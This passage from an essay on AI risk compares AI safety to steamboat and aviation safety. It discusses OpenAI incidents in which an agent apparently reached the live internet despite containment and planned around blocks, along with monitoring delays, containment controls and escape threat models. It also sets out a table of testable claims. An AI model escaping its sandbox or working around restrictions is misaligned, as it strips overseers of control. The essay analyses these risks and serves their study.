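An optimist can point out that this is how people made boilers and airplanes safer, only faster. The US Congress took 14 years to replace its weak steamboat law of 1838 with a strong one, while OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. The second incident was also much milder than the first, since the agent sent a chatbot some questions and attacked nobody. But the August repairs did not prevent it, and the weaknesses OpenAI's agents found afterwards suggest that the company had badly underestimated how many gaps remained. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October.

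OpenAI could learn from the accident because its monitoring detected the agent, its staff could still stop it, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. The delay of two and a half hours did no harm because the agent was only looking for the answer to a search question, but it might be far too long for a system that could copy itself elsewhere. The new control shortens the delay, but it works only on models running on OpenAI's own computers, and only after somebody has given the order. OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on containment during research. The incident is good evidence that the company can improve its containment, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to escape.

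The pause also doesn't show what a company would do under more pressure. OpenAI said stopping put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. A company that accepts an eleven-day delay might not accept a two-year one. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is encouraging in a different way, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, whereas steamboat owners seldom stopped before an explosion.

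### Can the claim that AI is different be wrong?

Some critics of AI pessimism object to all these differences because, whenever history suggests that the danger is small, the pessimist can say that superintelligence will be different. Since no superintelligence exists, the pessimist can give it any property the argument requires, including enough intelligence to get around any practical obstacle. Today's models can't count as evidence against the claim either, because it is about future ones. The critics add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output. If people can't explain the past with full archives, the critics argue, they should not trust armchair predictions about a machine that has no precedent.

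Defenders of the pessimists' method reply that we can't answer some questions by looking at history. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all mental work, but this is poor evidence that AI won't, because it is much clearer how AI could. Careful reasoning about what AI systems would be like may be the best way to judge whether people could lose control of them, even though it often goes wrong.

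The critics have identified a bad habit, but it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Admiral Leahy was wrong about the atomic bomb because he treated it as one more explosive. The point about slavery and the internet also proves less than the critics want. If an unprecedented system's behavior is unpredictable, nobody can predict that it will be safe. Optimists can protect their view from evidence too, for example by counting every fast advance as only an improvement in methods and every delay as proof of slow adoption. Narayanan avoids this by saying in advance that recursive self-improvement could break the pattern.

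Anyone who claims that AI is or isn't different could do the same. A fair test would require them to name the difference, explain how it affects the risk, and say what observation would count against them, all before the evidence comes in. The claims discussed above might look like this:

| Claim | How it would affect the risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands how AI models work | Developers can't foresee which situations will cause harm | Developers correctly predict the faults of several new models before training them |
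| AI agents plan around obstacles | Safeguards that stop accidental faults fail against repeated attempts | More capable agents respect a restriction even when testers have left a gap in it |
| Copies share the same flaws | One fault causes failures everywhere at once | Failures in copies of the same model turn out to be mostly unrelated |
| The first serious failure will be final | A stronger model passes the tests that caught weaker ones | Existing tests keep finding faults that researchers have secretly planted in stronger and stronger models |
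| AI is a normal technology | Slow adoption gives people time to respond | Serious harm comes from systems that no organization has adopted |

The Hugging Face attack already counts somewhat against the last claim, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was limited. The September incident fits the claim about planning, which would have been weakened if the agent had given up at the first block. The one-try argument is the hardest to test. Even if the tests found every planted fault in ten successive models, the eleventh might be the first able to defeat the tests. Such a record should still lower a pessimist's estimate of m, the chance that developers miss a flaw. A pessimist who says no record could lower it is no longer treating the question as one about evidence.

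OpenAI had a safety case before the September incident. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and OpenAI stopped the training run. A safety case for superintelligence would also need assumptions that people could check before a false one could kill anyone.
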